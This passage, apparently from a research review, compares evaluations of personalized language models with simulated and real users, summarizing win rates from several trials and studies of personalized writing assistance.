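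Many personalization methods have been tested only on simulated users. These tests can show which of two models is generally better, but the gain from personalization depends on individual judgments, where the simulation was weakest. GPT-4o also strongly favored whichever model came first. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time. Shuffling the order keeps this bias from favoring a particular model, but the bias still adds noise.

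The simulated users, played by GPT-4o, brought up general policy questions such as universal basic income, while real people also talked about abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users were also more polished and more flattering. When a real user became more flattering, the model being tested tended to do the same, but it tended to become less flattering when a simulated user did. The simulated users were too similar to one another, much more so than the real people they were based on. Users with invented tastes can have the opposite problem, as in the tests of reward models, where they differed too much.

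GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt, so better simulations may be possible. Predicting satisfaction is also hard for models acting as judges. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied people who received personalized research reports. It gave four language models the same material the users saw, plus six examples, and asked them to predict which outputs the users had disliked. None did better than always giving the more common answer.

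### Other trials with real users

Two smaller trials reported larger wins for personalized models. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each chose one answer from each of 15 pairs. They then compared GPT-4o's answers to 15 new prompts with versions adapted to their choices. In *FSPO* (2025), 50 people labeled preference pairs, and a model used these as examples when answering 11 questions.

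| Trial | People | Personalized model compared with | Share won by the personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Factorization* | 28 | GPT-4o | 67% |
| *FSPO* | 50 | Base model | 68% |
| *FSPO* | 50 | Model trained on diverse viewpoints | 72% |
| PRISM-X | 530 | Base model | 59% |
| PRISM-X | 530 | Pooled model | 51% |

The 67% has a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. Some of that lead may come from shared taste, since nobody tested this by swapping choices between volunteers. The *FSPO* comparison with a second trained model is closer to the test needed, but the personalized model beat that model more easily than it beat the base model, so the second model was probably a weak competitor. In PRISM-X, the personalized model also had a respectable lead over the base model, but nearly all of its advantage vanished against the pooled model.

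The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They estimated users' preferences and used them to choose among responses that several language models had already written. Choosing by the prompt alone had a predicted win rate of 54% against always using the model that people liked best on average. Choosing by both the prompt and the user's preferences raised it to 65%, so most of the gain came from knowing the user.

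Two differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to contradict PRISM-X. Fradkin and colleagues started from the most popular model, which already suits shared taste, whereas the base model in PRISM-X could still improve a lot in ways that most readers would like. Their system could also choose among responses from very different models, while the tuned models in PRISM-X were two variants of the same one, and individual taste matters more when there is more to choose from. The main weakness of Fradkin and colleagues' result is that the win rates are predictions. If the same estimates of a user's preferences were used both to choose the responses and to score them, errors in those estimates would make the gain look too large.

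Stating the user's preferences in the prompt worked about as well as choosing among models, and combining the two worked better than either alone. This is another reason not to generalize from PRISM-X, where prompting failed.

### Trials of writing

Trials of personalized writing are fewer and harder to interpret. The clearest result is still DITTO's success with people's own emails, though nobody knows how much of that success came from matching individual rather than shared preferences.

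*PersonaMail* (2026) compared a personalized email assistant with the usual combination of a Gemini chat window and Gmail. Both used the same language model, so the choice of model can't explain any difference between them. But their interfaces differed, so a preference for PersonaMail could come from its convenience rather than its personalization.

Readers may not notice the personalization. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators compared personalized and ordinary versions of a text and often answered "Both" because they couldn't tell them apart. The texts were long, and the two versions had similar content. But the annotators were judging imitations of someone else's style, and a writer might recognize her own habits more easily.

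Satisfaction ratings can also fail to reflect what matters to a writer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on a generic language model for an essay felt it was less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have cared less about their voice to begin with. Measuring how much people edit a text is not a good substitute for asking them either. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, people's ratings of a summary correlated at only −0.32 with how much they then edited it.

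A personalized model could produce a draft that matches a writer's taste perfectly but still doesn't feel like her own work. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalized AI undermined people's autonomy and ownership in writing. The study restricted how participants could use the assistant, so people who can direct it freely may feel differently.
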